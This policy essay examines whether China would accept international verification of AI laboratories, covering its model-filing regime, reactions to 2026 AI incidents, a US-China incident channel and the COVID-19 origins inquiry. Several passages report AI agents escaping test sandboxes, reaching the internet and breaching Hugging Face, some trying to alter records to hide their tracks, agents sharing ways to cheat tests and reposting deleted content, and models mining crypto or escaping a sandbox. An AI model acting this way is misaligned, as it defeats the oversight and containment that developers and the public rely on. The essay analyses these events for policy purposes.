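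The latest batch also extends the system to new kinds of product, with three services that run on phones and one that imitates human companionship or conversation. According to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple's AI service has also completed filing for tablets and laptops. An American company has accepted Chinese review as a condition of entering the market, which is how Beijing thinks foreign AI suppliers should behave.

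Testing for frontier risks has advanced mostly outside the filing system. In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. But the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories, according to AI Safety in China. In March, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring international recognition of test results.

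In September, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks from AI, according to a headline in AI Safety in China, and TC260 discussed loss of control in its new governance framework. But neither step appears to have added a dangerous-capability test to the filing procedure. Chinese frontier rules do not require regular red-teaming, according to Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing. In an interview quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, she said the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government".

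### From domestic review to foreign review

One argument for treating filing as a precedent is that Chinese companies already routinely give people outside the company test results before launch and, on request, details of their training data that they would never show a competitor. The state has forms, a written standard and officials who handle dozens of cases a month. If a Chinese laboratory can test a model to a published standard, it could also pass the signed result to a foreign government, and the two countries might eventually recognise each other's tests. On this view, foreign review would only require sharing a report that already exists.

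Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among the services filed by March 2025. Review has not stopped Chinese developers from staying within months of the frontier, so Beijing would find it hard to argue that testing before release is impractical or would ruin its companies.

A Chinese company's filing does not indicate that Beijing would share the same information with a rival government, because the company is disclosing it to a government that could have demanded it anyway. Filing may make foreign review less likely, because it lets Beijing reply that its models have already passed an inspection, much as the foreign ministry cited China's own laws when asked about a slowdown.

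The two governments would also have little use for each other's current review results. Information control was a central goal of all three of China's early regulations on algorithms and AI, as the Carnegie Endowment found in 2023. Washington gains nothing from learning that a model's answers about martyrs are respectful. Beijing would not want to hand over the keyword lists, each with at least 10,000 entries, because they would show in detail what its censors worry about. Mutual recognition would need a new test for a danger that both governments fear.

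A bigger difficulty is that the interim measures exempt research and internal use from filing. A company could train a model larger than any treaty allowed, use it only to speed up its own research and never have to file. The national standard covers training data but not the number of chips or operations used in training, which is where most verification proposals begin. AI Safety in China reports that two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, found that China also lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track their spread.

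Little of what the reviewers learn becomes public. The 2022 rules bar them from disclosing commercial secrets, and the interim measures impose a similar duty. Users of a generative AI service see the model's name and filing number. CAICT discloses a little more. In July 2025, it published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two of them high-risk. ChinAI points out that most of CAICT's published results are anonymous, so a foreign government could not use them to check a particular model.

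Beijing could fix much of this without consulting anyone abroad. It could require developers to file when a training run passes a certain size, or before they use a powerful model internally. It could also fail any model that gives serious help with a weapon, whatever its average score. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed an AI law that would make developers monitor and assess extreme risks throughout a model's life. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) noted that the state planning agency said in July 2026 it would speed up work on an AI law.

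Stronger domestic supervision also has high-level support. A Central Committee decision in July 2024 called for an AI safety supervision system, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). By the usual ranking of Party texts, that decision carries far more authority than anything Beijing has published about foreign checks. The decision did not specify which risks the system should cover.

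### Does the regulator have to be independent?

A foreign government that relied on Chinese test results would also be relying on Chinese regulators. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would give national regulators the power to stop training runs and revoke licences, and would protect those regulators from political interference. That protection is hard to imagine in China, where the main AI regulator is an organ of the Communist Party.

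Earlier attempts to separate regulation from politics went badly. China created an electricity regulator in the early 2000s, never gave it control of prices, and abolished it in 2013. In 2020, regulators approved the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group, then halted it two days before trading was due to begin, reportedly on Xi's orders. Regulators who can reverse a decision that quickly can be tough on companies, but they would presumably approve a dangerous model just as quickly if the leadership wanted one.

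Local governments are another problem because they want successful AI companies. When Beijing began its campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Enforcement improved only after the central government sent its own inspectors.

No comparable cheating has come to light in AI filing, but the incentives look similar. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) promotes the city's lead in registered models. City officials also coach companies one by one and have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This may simply be good service, but it is odd for a reviewer to help companies pass and then advertise how many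 did.

Enforcement also tends to come in campaigns. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree. This shows that they have plenty of power over companies, but a treaty requires consistent enforcement throughout the year.

The criticism is valid, but no national regulator is neutral in a dispute between its own government and a foreign one, and the American testing centre is part of the Commerce Department. A treaty can work without independent regulators if the regulators are competent and outsiders can check their work, as IAEA inspectors do in China's civil nuclear industry. A treaty that relied on filing would need a similar outside check, for instance by letting foreign testers repeat a random selection of the Chinese tests.

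### Who would answer the phone

It isn't clear which Chinese body Washington should work with. The Cyberspace Administration can compel developers, but its expertise is mostly in content. CAICT has begun to test for relevant dangers, and its parent ministry already hosts chemical weapons inspectors. But CAICT's evaluations are voluntary, so it would need another body's authority to demand an unreleased model.

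The China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted in Paris in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its address is at Tsinghua University, which also provides several of its best-known experts. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. It gives concerned scientists a platform, and in July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, according to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*.

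The Association does not test models itself, but several of its members do, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these members' work is sometimes unclear. Another member, a research centre under the industry ministry, has an arm that serves the defence industry, and American security officials would probably consider that link before agreeing to share test methods.

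The Association would be a sensible place to discuss how to test for loss of control, and its members could run trials with foreign laboratories. But it has no known power to make DeepSeek hand over a model, or to release a result that the Cyberspace Administration wanted to keep secret. A verification agreement would need the signature of a body with both powers.

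## Whether a serious AI incident would change Beijing's position

If China's leaders were frightened enough, they could probably give one agency both powers within weeks. The Center for American Progress reports that some AI experts and former officials see this year's accidents with AI agents as an opening for cooperation with China. On the hopeful view, a serious incident would convince the leadership that AI was more dangerous than it had thought and that a failure in either country could hurt both. Beijing would then care more about learning about American laboratories than about keeping Chinese ones secret, and would accept checks at home.

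The weakest part of this argument is the claim that secrecy would matter less after an incident. Beijing would have more reason to want information about American laboratories, but its own laboratories' secrets would be just as valuable, and perhaps more so if inspectors could find the same fault in Chinese systems. In the earlier model of Beijing's choice, an incident raises the chance of catastrophe, *c*, but does not reduce the harm from exposure, *e*. Beijing might still accept verification if *c* rose far enough.

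Beijing's response would also depend on which country's laboratories it fears. Suppose it puts the danger from American laboratories at 10% and from Chinese ones at 1%. With the model's invented numbers, a deal has to cut the total danger by at least eight percentage points. Checks on Chinese laboratories alone could cut it by one point at most, so Beijing would refuse them. Checks in both countries could cut it by eight points or more. An American accident would therefore make Beijing more willing to accept verification mainly if Washington opened its laboratories too.

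### What the agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, when the agents could not solve tasks, they found ways out of the closed environments meant to contain them, left notes for one another and reached the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an American research group that investigated the breach, found that at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering their own records to cover their tracks.

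OpenAI took days to notice that its own model had attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unidentified AI agent was responsible. OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their own logs on 18 or 19 July, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in 观察者网's *中国AI成功救场后，OpenAI才发觉自家模型闯祸了* (2026). Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it.

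Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during tests, and Google and Meta reported similar cases. In *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？*, an article for the Shanghai news site The Paper, Hu and Qin (2026) caution that not every case was an escape, because testers had mistakenly left some of these models connected to the internet.

These incidents did far less damage than the disaster imagined in the hopeful argument, so they are better evidence of how Beijing reacts to a warning than of how it would react to a catastrophe.

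### Chinese reactions

The first reaction in state media was patriotic. Hugging Face had tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack, but their safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. A *Global Times* commentary on 22 July said in its headline that China had come to the rescue, but ChinaTalk found that Hugging Face had used the model mostly to reconstruct the attack afterwards.

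A day later, the same newspaper published *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), which blamed the closed American approach to AI. But it also quoted Liu Dian of Fudan University, who wanted the two countries to cooperate on "risk monitoring and security response". He did not propose that either country monitor the other's laboratories.

Helen Toner, who directs the research centre CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks the best way to influence China is to "honestly show what we're observing and what we're doing about it", according to the Center for American Progress. This idea had a small test on 26 August, when OpenAI and the independent investigators published detailed reports on the breach, with Chinese translations. Three days later, *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, published a sober account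 that drew heavily on them. The article described detecting such behaviour as a problem that safety researchers could no longer avoid, but recommended no policy.

The reports evidently reached Chinese readers and gave them substantive information. But they did not soften the political response, since Yuyuan Tantian published its attack on Anthropic the next day and called for outside audits of American companies. Toner's advice may still be right, because officials who learn the facts now could use them later, and a private briefing might persuade them more than a public report.

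The strongest official reaction came from the Ministry of State Security. On 17 September, CCTV News carried the ministry's warning about another case, in which AI agents linked to OpenAI had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June and posted more than 10,000 messages. The agents used names like "OAI researcher no. 26", shared ways to cheat on tests and evade restrictions, and created backup pages when administrators deleted their posts. The ministry warned of harm spreading across borders. This shows that the security services are following American incidents closely, but the ministry presented its warning as safety advice to the Chinese public.

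Chinese officials and advisers have mostly looked for a remedy in domestic rules. He Bo, a legal specialist at CAICT, told the newspaper *Time Weekly* in August that China's legal framework for AI had largely taken shape and that the main task was to enforce it. Zhao Jingwu (2026) writes in *Legal Daily* that a new national plan calls for better assessment and filing of AI agents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. The incidents may have sped up this work, but it had already begun. Beijing issued guidelines on agents in May, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and TC260 has updated its framework every year since 2024.

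An American accident can also persuade people in China to go faster. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the dangers that worried American companies. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Xu also acknowledged the need for balance, but his remark suggests that fear may not lead directly to restraint.

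### When Chinese models misbehaved

Chinese models have also had accidents. While researchers linked to Alibaba were training an agent called ROME, it tried to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, without being instructed to do either. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the behaviour set off internal security alarms and that the researchers tightened the restrictions on the model. They described the episode in a technical paper posted on 31 December 2025, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. Axios did not report it until the following March.

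In August 2026, an American security company, Frontier Security, disclosed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment designed by Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that the model did not try to attack anyone else's website and that Moonshot did not immediately comment. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributed the escape to a configuration flaw and recorded no direct harm.

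The ROME case became public through a Chinese research paper, and the Kimi case through testing by a foreign company, Frontier Security. Neither disclosure came from the Chinese government. The ROME paper is encouraging because the researchers volunteered an embarrassing fact, but they chose what to include and when to publish. Frontier Security could test Kimi only because Moonshot had released it. If an unreleased Chinese model escaped, foreigners would depend on the company or the government to tell them.

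ChinaTalk reported that Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, responded to the Hugging Face breach by calling for more rigorous disclosure of AI incidents that separated confirmed facts from speculation. China's 2025 national emergency plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Better disclosure and the emergency plan would both help China's authorities learn of an accident, which they would have to do before they could warn anyone else.

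### The Party's interest in American laboratories

The Center for American Progress argues that China has reason to cooperate because a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten Communist Party rule. The think tank supposes that the Party believes it has Chinese laboratories under control, and so worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. Beijing should therefore want to know how Washington plans to prevent this.

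The argument does not require goodwill, and it fits the state security minister's concern for the regime. But the think tank infers the Party's fears from its general interests and from Xi's speeches, not from any Chinese statement that American laboratories are the main danger.

Fear of American AI can also lead to a policy of technological independence. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank tied to the state security ministry. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), he saw Anthropic's decision to give Mythos only to selected users as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and concluded that China urgently needed independent technology. He also supported multilateral cooperation on AI risks, but did not ask for access to Anthropic's laboratory.

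Technological independence would not protect China from an escaped American AI agent, which could attack Chinese networks whether or not anyone in China used the model. The survival argument therefore gives Beijing a good reason to want checks on American laboratories, but a much weaker one to accept checks on Chinese laboratories, especially if the Party thinks it already controls them. Beijing would accept checks at home mainly in exchange for access to American laboratories.

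### Four imagined incidents

Beijing's likely response depends on where an incident starts and whom it hurts. This prediction is for an accident far more serious than those of 2026, such as one that shuts down hospitals or payment systems for several days.

| Incident | Beijing's likely first response | Likely effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| American laboratory, harm in China | Demand records and an inquiry into the company | Beijing seeks checks on American laboratories and may have to offer some in return |
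| Chinese laboratory, harm in China | Stop the system, punish those responsible and restrict reporting | Stricter domestic review without foreigners |
| Chinese laboratory, harm abroad | Question the evidence and investigate alone | A written explanation, unless many countries demand more |
| Unknown origin | Suspect a foreign attack | Possibly a joint examination of records |

An American accident that hurt China is the most likely of the four to lead to mutual verification. China has asked for stronger monitoring of the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned on its territory, and it would have a similar grievance against an American AI company. Washington would presumably insist on equal access before letting Chinese experts read a laboratory's logs, and the two governments might then bargain over what each would show. But Beijing would first have to believe that the incident was an accident,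 because it would prepare to retaliate if it suspected sabotage.

If a Chinese laboratory caused harm at home, the leadership would have strong reason to act but little reason to involve foreigners. It can order a company to stop, extend filing requirements to internal models and send inspectors from Beijing, as it did when provinces hid their pollution. Inviting foreign experts would expose the failures of Chinese regulators as well as those of the company. The incident could still help verification indirectly. ChinaTalk cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who argues that China will not take meaningful action on AI safety until it sees the issue as a domestic priority, much as happened with climate policy. A regulator that had learned to monitor Chinese training runs in response would later have evidence it could show to outsiders.

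If a Chinese laboratory's model caused harm abroad, Beijing would be on the defensive. It could say that anyone might have downloaded the model and removed its safeguards, which would often be true. Responsibility would be harder to deny if the model had never been released, but then the evidence would be inside China. Beijing would probably offer the results of its own investigation and reject a foreign one, as its refusal of a second international study of COVID-19's origins suggests. Pressure from many developing countries could change this, since concern for their opinion helped persuade China to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

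An incident of unknown origin would be the most dangerous at first. For several days in July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, and OpenAI did not know either. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might well have suspected an American intelligence agency. Yet uncertainty could also make a joint inquiry easier, because neither government would have to start by admitting fault. Each would want to know whether the agent came from the other country, and a convincing denial would require evidence from developers' logs. I expect this would lead to a technical exchange only if the two sides had already agreed on what records to keep and how to share them.

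### Blame and fading attention

Past crises between China and the United States have often cut off communication between them. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, points out that after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China suspended law enforcement and climate talks as well as military ones. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. An AI disaster that looked like an attack could easily have the same effect.

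Kimmel also asked two groups to rate twelve possible subjects for official AI talks. Seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China gave only two subjects a better-than-even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety were more hopeful about nearly every subject. The sample was tiny and came from Kimmel's own contacts and referrals.

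Attention may also fade before negotiators finish. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit in November, four months after the Hugging Face breach, mentioned no new measure to prevent such escapes. But *Qiushi* published its warning the same month, so the subject had not disappeared. Frequent small accidents might keep officials interested, or might lead them to see accidents as normal and survivable.

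Even a severe crisis may produce only limited agreements at first. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962. The following year they agreed to a hotline and a test ban without inspectors. They did not sign a treaty that put inspectors at each other's missile sites until 1987.

### What an incident dialogue could lead to

The closest recent parallel is the US-China channel for reporting AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent suggested on 20 September that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Both governments announced the channel six days later. The summer's accidents probably helped bring it about, though Xiao Qian's proposal predated them.

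In a proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue built around such notices. The two countries would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information, set notification procedures, and consult after an incident to review it. Technical officials and industry representatives would take part alongside diplomats.

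Under an earlier outline by Elmgren and Koh, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, participation in the notification channel would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, and the two sides would exchange technical facts without assigning blame. Elmgren and Koh chose these limits partly to make the channel acceptable to both governments. They suggest civilian hosts, such as the State Department and China's foreign ministry, each supported by an agency with AI expertise. The existing military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, so it would be useless during a two-day attack like the one on Hugging Face.

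The outline defines an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. By that definition, neither the Hugging Face breach nor the ROME episode would clearly have required a notice, though Elmgren and Koh also want regular exchanges outside emergencies. A voluntary channel cannot reveal an accident that a government hides or a company has not noticed. OpenAI could not have warned anyone on 13 July, because it did not yet know its agents were responsible.

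The review after an incident could grow into verification. If China reported that an unreleased model had escaped and that its developer had shut it down, American officials would want to know how it got out and whether copies were still running. At first they would have only China's written answers. In later cases, the two governments could agree to exchange digitally signed extracts from the logs, and eventually to let specialists from both countries question the engineers. Opening the records of one failure would be a much smaller concession than opening a whole laboratory. But China would have to make it just when it was most embarrassed, and the voluntary channel that Elmgren and Koh describe would let it decline.

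## The COVID-19 origins investigation as a test of crisis-driven acceptance

China's record on investigating the origins of COVID-19 is mixed. In early 2021 it hosted a joint study with the World Health Organization (WHO), but that July it refused a WHO proposal to audit laboratories in Wuhan, where doctors had found the first cases. Sceptics can cite this refusal as evidence that even a catastrophe would not persuade Beijing to admit AI inspectors. The lesson for AI does not depend on the source of the virus, which remains unresolved.

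### Two requests in the spring of 2020

On 19 April 2020, Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry into the pandemic. Within days, Prime Minister Scott Morrison suggested giving the WHO or another body powers like those of weapons inspectors, so that it could enter a country where an outbreak had begun. China's ambassador in Canberra responded that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine. In May, China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and announced tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley. Restrictions on wine, coal and other goods followed.

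Beijing gave other reasons for these measures. It had begun investigating barley prices in 2018, and it said the beef had labelling problems. But the call for an inquiry was on the list of 14 grievances that the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists in November 2020. At a press conference in July 2021, the foreign ministry blamed the poor relationship partly on Australian moves to "grossly interfere in China's domestic affairs" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2021* (2021)).

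Yet on 18 May 2020, the day China announced the barley tariffs, Xi Jinping told the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, that China supported a review of the global response once the virus was under control. The next day, the Assembly adopted resolution WHA73.1 by consensus, with China's support and more than 130 countries as sponsors. According to WHO's (2021) report on the joint study, governments asked the director-general to identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus, meaning the animal it came from, through efforts such as "scientific and collaborative field missions".

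Australia had wanted an independent inquiry, and its prime minister, Scott Morrison, had wanted inspectors with a right of entry. The World Health Assembly's resolution asked for cooperation with the host country and did not name China. It also asked for a search for an animal source, which left laboratories out of the mandate. Most of the world's governments sponsored the resolution, and they were harder for Beijing to dismiss than one American ally. Because the wording and the sponsors both changed, it is hard to tell which mattered more to Beijing.

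### A study on agreed terms

The WHO and China agreed terms of reference on 31 July 2020 (WHO, 2020). Researchers would first carry out short studies in Wuhan, using hospital records, death registers, stored blood and information about the Huanan market, where many early patients had worked or shopped. Longer studies would follow, possibly in other countries. Under the terms, no hypothesis would be excluded, but none of the listed studies was a laboratory audit. The closest was a suggestion to test stored blood from high-risk groups, including laboratory workers.

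China and WHO both had to approve the international team. WHO sent Beijing a list of ten experts on 30 September 2020, and Beijing replied on 15 October that it had no objection. The visit still depended on Chinese travel permits, and in early January 2021 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, complained publicly that China had not finalised them. The foreign experts reached Wuhan on 14 January, more than a year after the outbreak began.

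The study lasted 28 days. The team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members, and the international members spent the first 14 days in quarantine, working by video. The team agreed all site visits in advance, partly because of Chinese health rules, and went to hospitals, markets and disease control centres. On 3 February it visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses.

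Chinese scientists had done most of the research before the international experts arrived. Staff at 233 health institutions had searched 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019 for earlier cases. They found 92 patients whose symptoms could have been caused by COVID-19, but later tests and reviews ruled out all of them. The international experts examined this work and asked for further analysis, some of which their Chinese colleagues completed during the visit.

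In WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021), the team's leader, Peter Ben Embarek, explained that it reached its conclusions by consensus and that members would have recorded any disagreement they could not settle. Either half of the team could still keep a finding out of the agreed conclusions. An AI inspectorate that worked by consensus would have the same weakness, because experts from the inspected country could block an unwelcome finding. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this by giving both governments all the evidence.

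### The dispute over raw data

Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said in February 2021 that the team had asked for raw data on the 174 known cases from December 2019 and received only a summary. Ben Embarek was more diplomatic, saying that they had seen a great deal of data. He added that privacy laws in China and many other countries restrict sharing personal details, and that some records were hard to assemble because they came from hundreds of clinics. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson later said that some data could not be copied or taken out of China because it contained personal information, Rappler reported.

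Privacy was a real constraint, but removing patients' names or letting foreign investigators read the records in Wuhan would have solved much of the problem. Similarly, American experts could not check a summary of a Chinese laboratory's AI safety tests without the raw logs.

The joint team's report, published on 30 March 2021, rated transmission through an intermediate animal as "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident as "extremely unlikely". Its case against a laboratory incident relied partly on what the Wuhan laboratories reported about their own viruses, safety and staff health. Ben Embarek acknowledged that the team had not done a full audit of the laboratories, and said they had received less attention because they were not the study's main focus.

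Tedros said the same day that the assessment of a possible laboratory leak was not extensive enough, and offered to send further missions with specialists, according to UN News' *COVID-19 origins report inconclusive* (2021). Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, expressed concern about the lack of access to "complete, original data and samples", as quoted in Axios' *WHO chief* (2021). The study produced much new information but did not settle the question that most divided China from its critics.

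### The refusal of laboratory audits

On 16 July 2021, Tedros proposed five priorities for a second phase. They included further studies in China and "audits of relevant laboratories and research institutions" in the area of the first known cases, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO eyes China lab audits next in COVID origin probe* (2021).

Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan six days later. Wang and Zhang (2021), in *WHO's tracing proposal called unacceptable*, quote him as saying it "disrespects common sense and defies science". China had sent WHO its own proposals on 4 July. It wanted researchers to look for early infections in other countries and study possible animal hosts around the world. China therefore refused this plan for a second phase but did not reject all further research.

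Zeng argued that WHO's experts had already visited the Wuhan laboratory and found a leak extremely unlikely, so there was no need to look again. That visit was short and did not include an audit, yet he used it as a reason to refuse one. Beijing could do the same with AI if an early, limited inspection found nothing wrong. An AI agreement would need to specify what inspectors could conclude from a first visit and when they could return.

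| | What China accepted | What it refused or did not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Access to sites | Visits agreed in advance | Audits of laboratories in Wuhan |
| Patient records | Summaries, analyses and some raw data | Full raw data on the early cases |
| Laboratory information | Presentations and discussions with staff | Staff health records and biosafety documents that WHO later requested |
| Duration | 28 days, half of them in quarantine | A second phase that reopened the laboratory question |

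On the day of Zeng's refusal, the foreign ministry called for WHO to investigate Fort Detrick, a US Army base in Maryland that hosts biological research. This may only have been meant to deflect attention from Wuhan. But Washington did not offer to open the base in return for access to the Wuhan laboratories, so nobody learned whether China would have accepted a reciprocal audit.

### Requests still unmet

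In 2021, WHO set up a permanent advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, known as SAGO, with 27 experts from China and other countries. Chinese scientists and health officials gave it presentations. Chinese researchers followed up a recommendation of the joint study by testing 43,850 blood samples from Wuhan donors, and found no sign of infection before December 2019. The joint team had planned for both Chinese and foreign laboratories to analyse such samples. In March 2023, SAGO examined newly released genetic data from the Huanan market, about three years after Chinese researchers collected the samples.

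The dispute became more openly political in April 2025, when the White House launched a website that blamed a laboratory leak in China. Beijing issued a white paper 12 days later, restating its case that the virus may have originated in the United States (Free Malaysia Today, *Beijing says Covid-19 originated in US in response to Trump's claim*, 2025) and calling for a thorough investigation there (China's National Health Commission, *China releases white paper on Covid-19 prevention, control and origins tracing*, 2025).

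When SAGO reported on 27 June 2025, China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories, according to WHO (2025). SAGO judged that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it could neither prove nor rule out a laboratory accident without more information.

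Like China, Germany and the United States did not give WHO all the information it needed when asked, according to SAGO in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). SAGO members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors. Three days after publication, China's National Health Commission rejected part of the report and alleged "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025).

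In 2026, 23 of SAGO's original members wrote in *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, that there could be no certainty until governments met the requests for information or more data became available. The argument resumed in the United States in July, after the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, a former senior health official, were released (Carlson, 2026, *Animal spillover?*). There is no public sign that China has since agreed to laboratory audits.

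### SARS and the 2004 laboratory accident

China also hid the extent of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, before letting in foreign experts. The first cases appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, but the government did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. A WHO team waited in Beijing until April for permission to visit Guangdong. That month, Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, revealed that hospitals in Beijing were treating many more patients than the government had admitted. WHO experts then visited military hospitals in the capital, but Chinese officials asked them not to disclose details of what they saw.

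On 20 April 2003, the government raised its count of confirmed cases in Beijing from 37 to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor from their Party posts. Cooperation with WHO improved considerably. WHO had begun advising travellers to avoid the affected parts of China, and it lifted its warning for Beijing in June, once the outbreak was under control.

A year later, SARS escaped from a government virology institute in Beijing. Nine people fell ill and one died. China acknowledged the accident, accepted the resignation of the head of its national disease control centre, and let WHO experts take part in the investigation at the institute. But the outbreak was small, and its source was hard to dispute because laboratory staff had been infected.

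SARS also led WHO's members, including China, to adopt revised International Health Regulations in 2005, which took effect in 2007. WHO can now act on information from other sources without waiting for a government to report an outbreak. It can ask the government to verify the information, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government declines WHO's help, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. The regulations call this process "verification", but they give WHO no right to enter a country.

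### What differed

In 2003, WHO could help China contain an unfamiliar disease and could lift travel warnings that were hurting its economy. By July 2021, China had few infections and had closed its own borders, so WHO had little to offer in return for an audit.

The potential blame was also far greater in 2021 than in 2003, when the leadership could settle the matter by punishing a minister and a mayor. SAGO cites estimates of at least $11–16 trillion in economic losses from the pandemic, and the US state of Missouri had already sued China for damages. An audit might have cleared the Wuhan laboratories, but it could also have supported claims against the Chinese state.

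The collapse in relations with Washington cannot fully explain the refusal. WHO staff made a field visit to Wuhan on 20 and 21 January 2020, three weeks after WHO learned of the outbreak. In February, a joint mission of 25 Chinese and foreign experts, including Americans, spent nine days studying the disease and China's response. China accepted that mission within weeks, even though relations were already poor. A visit to study the virus's origins took almost a year longer to arrange.

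The same organisation sent both missions, and both concerned the same disease, so their different purposes could plausibly explain the delay. But the February mission was also less intrusive. Only some of its members went to Wuhan, and they went to see how doctors were treating patients and slowing the spread of the disease, not to look for its source.

### From Wuhan to an AI laboratory

The sceptics' argument has four steps:

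1. The pandemic was a worse crisis than most AI incidents would be.
2. China still refused to let outsiders audit its laboratories.
3. AI verification would require similar access.
4. An AI crisis would therefore not persuade China to accept verification.

The first premise is right about the harm. Governments reported more than seven million deaths, and WHO estimates that at least 20 million people died. But a disaster makes inspection more attractive to a government only if it believes the places to be inspected are dangerous. Beijing denied that the Wuhan laboratories had caused the pandemic, so the deaths gave it little reason of its own to want an audit. Chinese officials already accept that AI could escape human control. If they themselves traced a disaster to a frontier model, they would have their own reason to want checks, unlike in 2021.

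The second premise is accurate about audits, but China had let foreign experts visit one of those laboratories and question its staff. An argument about AI should reflect both the visit and the refusal.

The third premise is the weakest. An inquiry that assigns blame examines what one party did before a disaster. If that party cooperates, it may clear its name, but it may also provide evidence against itself. Checks on future conduct apply to both parties before anyone knows who will break the rules, and each learns something about the other. Routine chemical weapons inspections in China are checks of this kind, as are most proposals for AI verification.

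Under international civil aviation rules, crash investigators work to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and the country that manufactured the aircraft may take part. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, American investigators joined the Chinese inquiry. Three years later, Chinese authorities had still not published a final report. The rules, agreed before the crash, gave foreigners a place in the investigation but did not ensure that the public would learn its result.

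The distinction would be harder to maintain for AI. Logs kept to show that a company respected a training limit could later show that it caused an accident. A request to inspect a suspected secret site is also an accusation, even under a treaty designed to prevent future harm. Beijing's response to the COVID-19 origins investigation is therefore weak evidence about whether it would sign an AI agreement, but stronger evidence about how it might behave if an inspection threatened to expose a serious violation.

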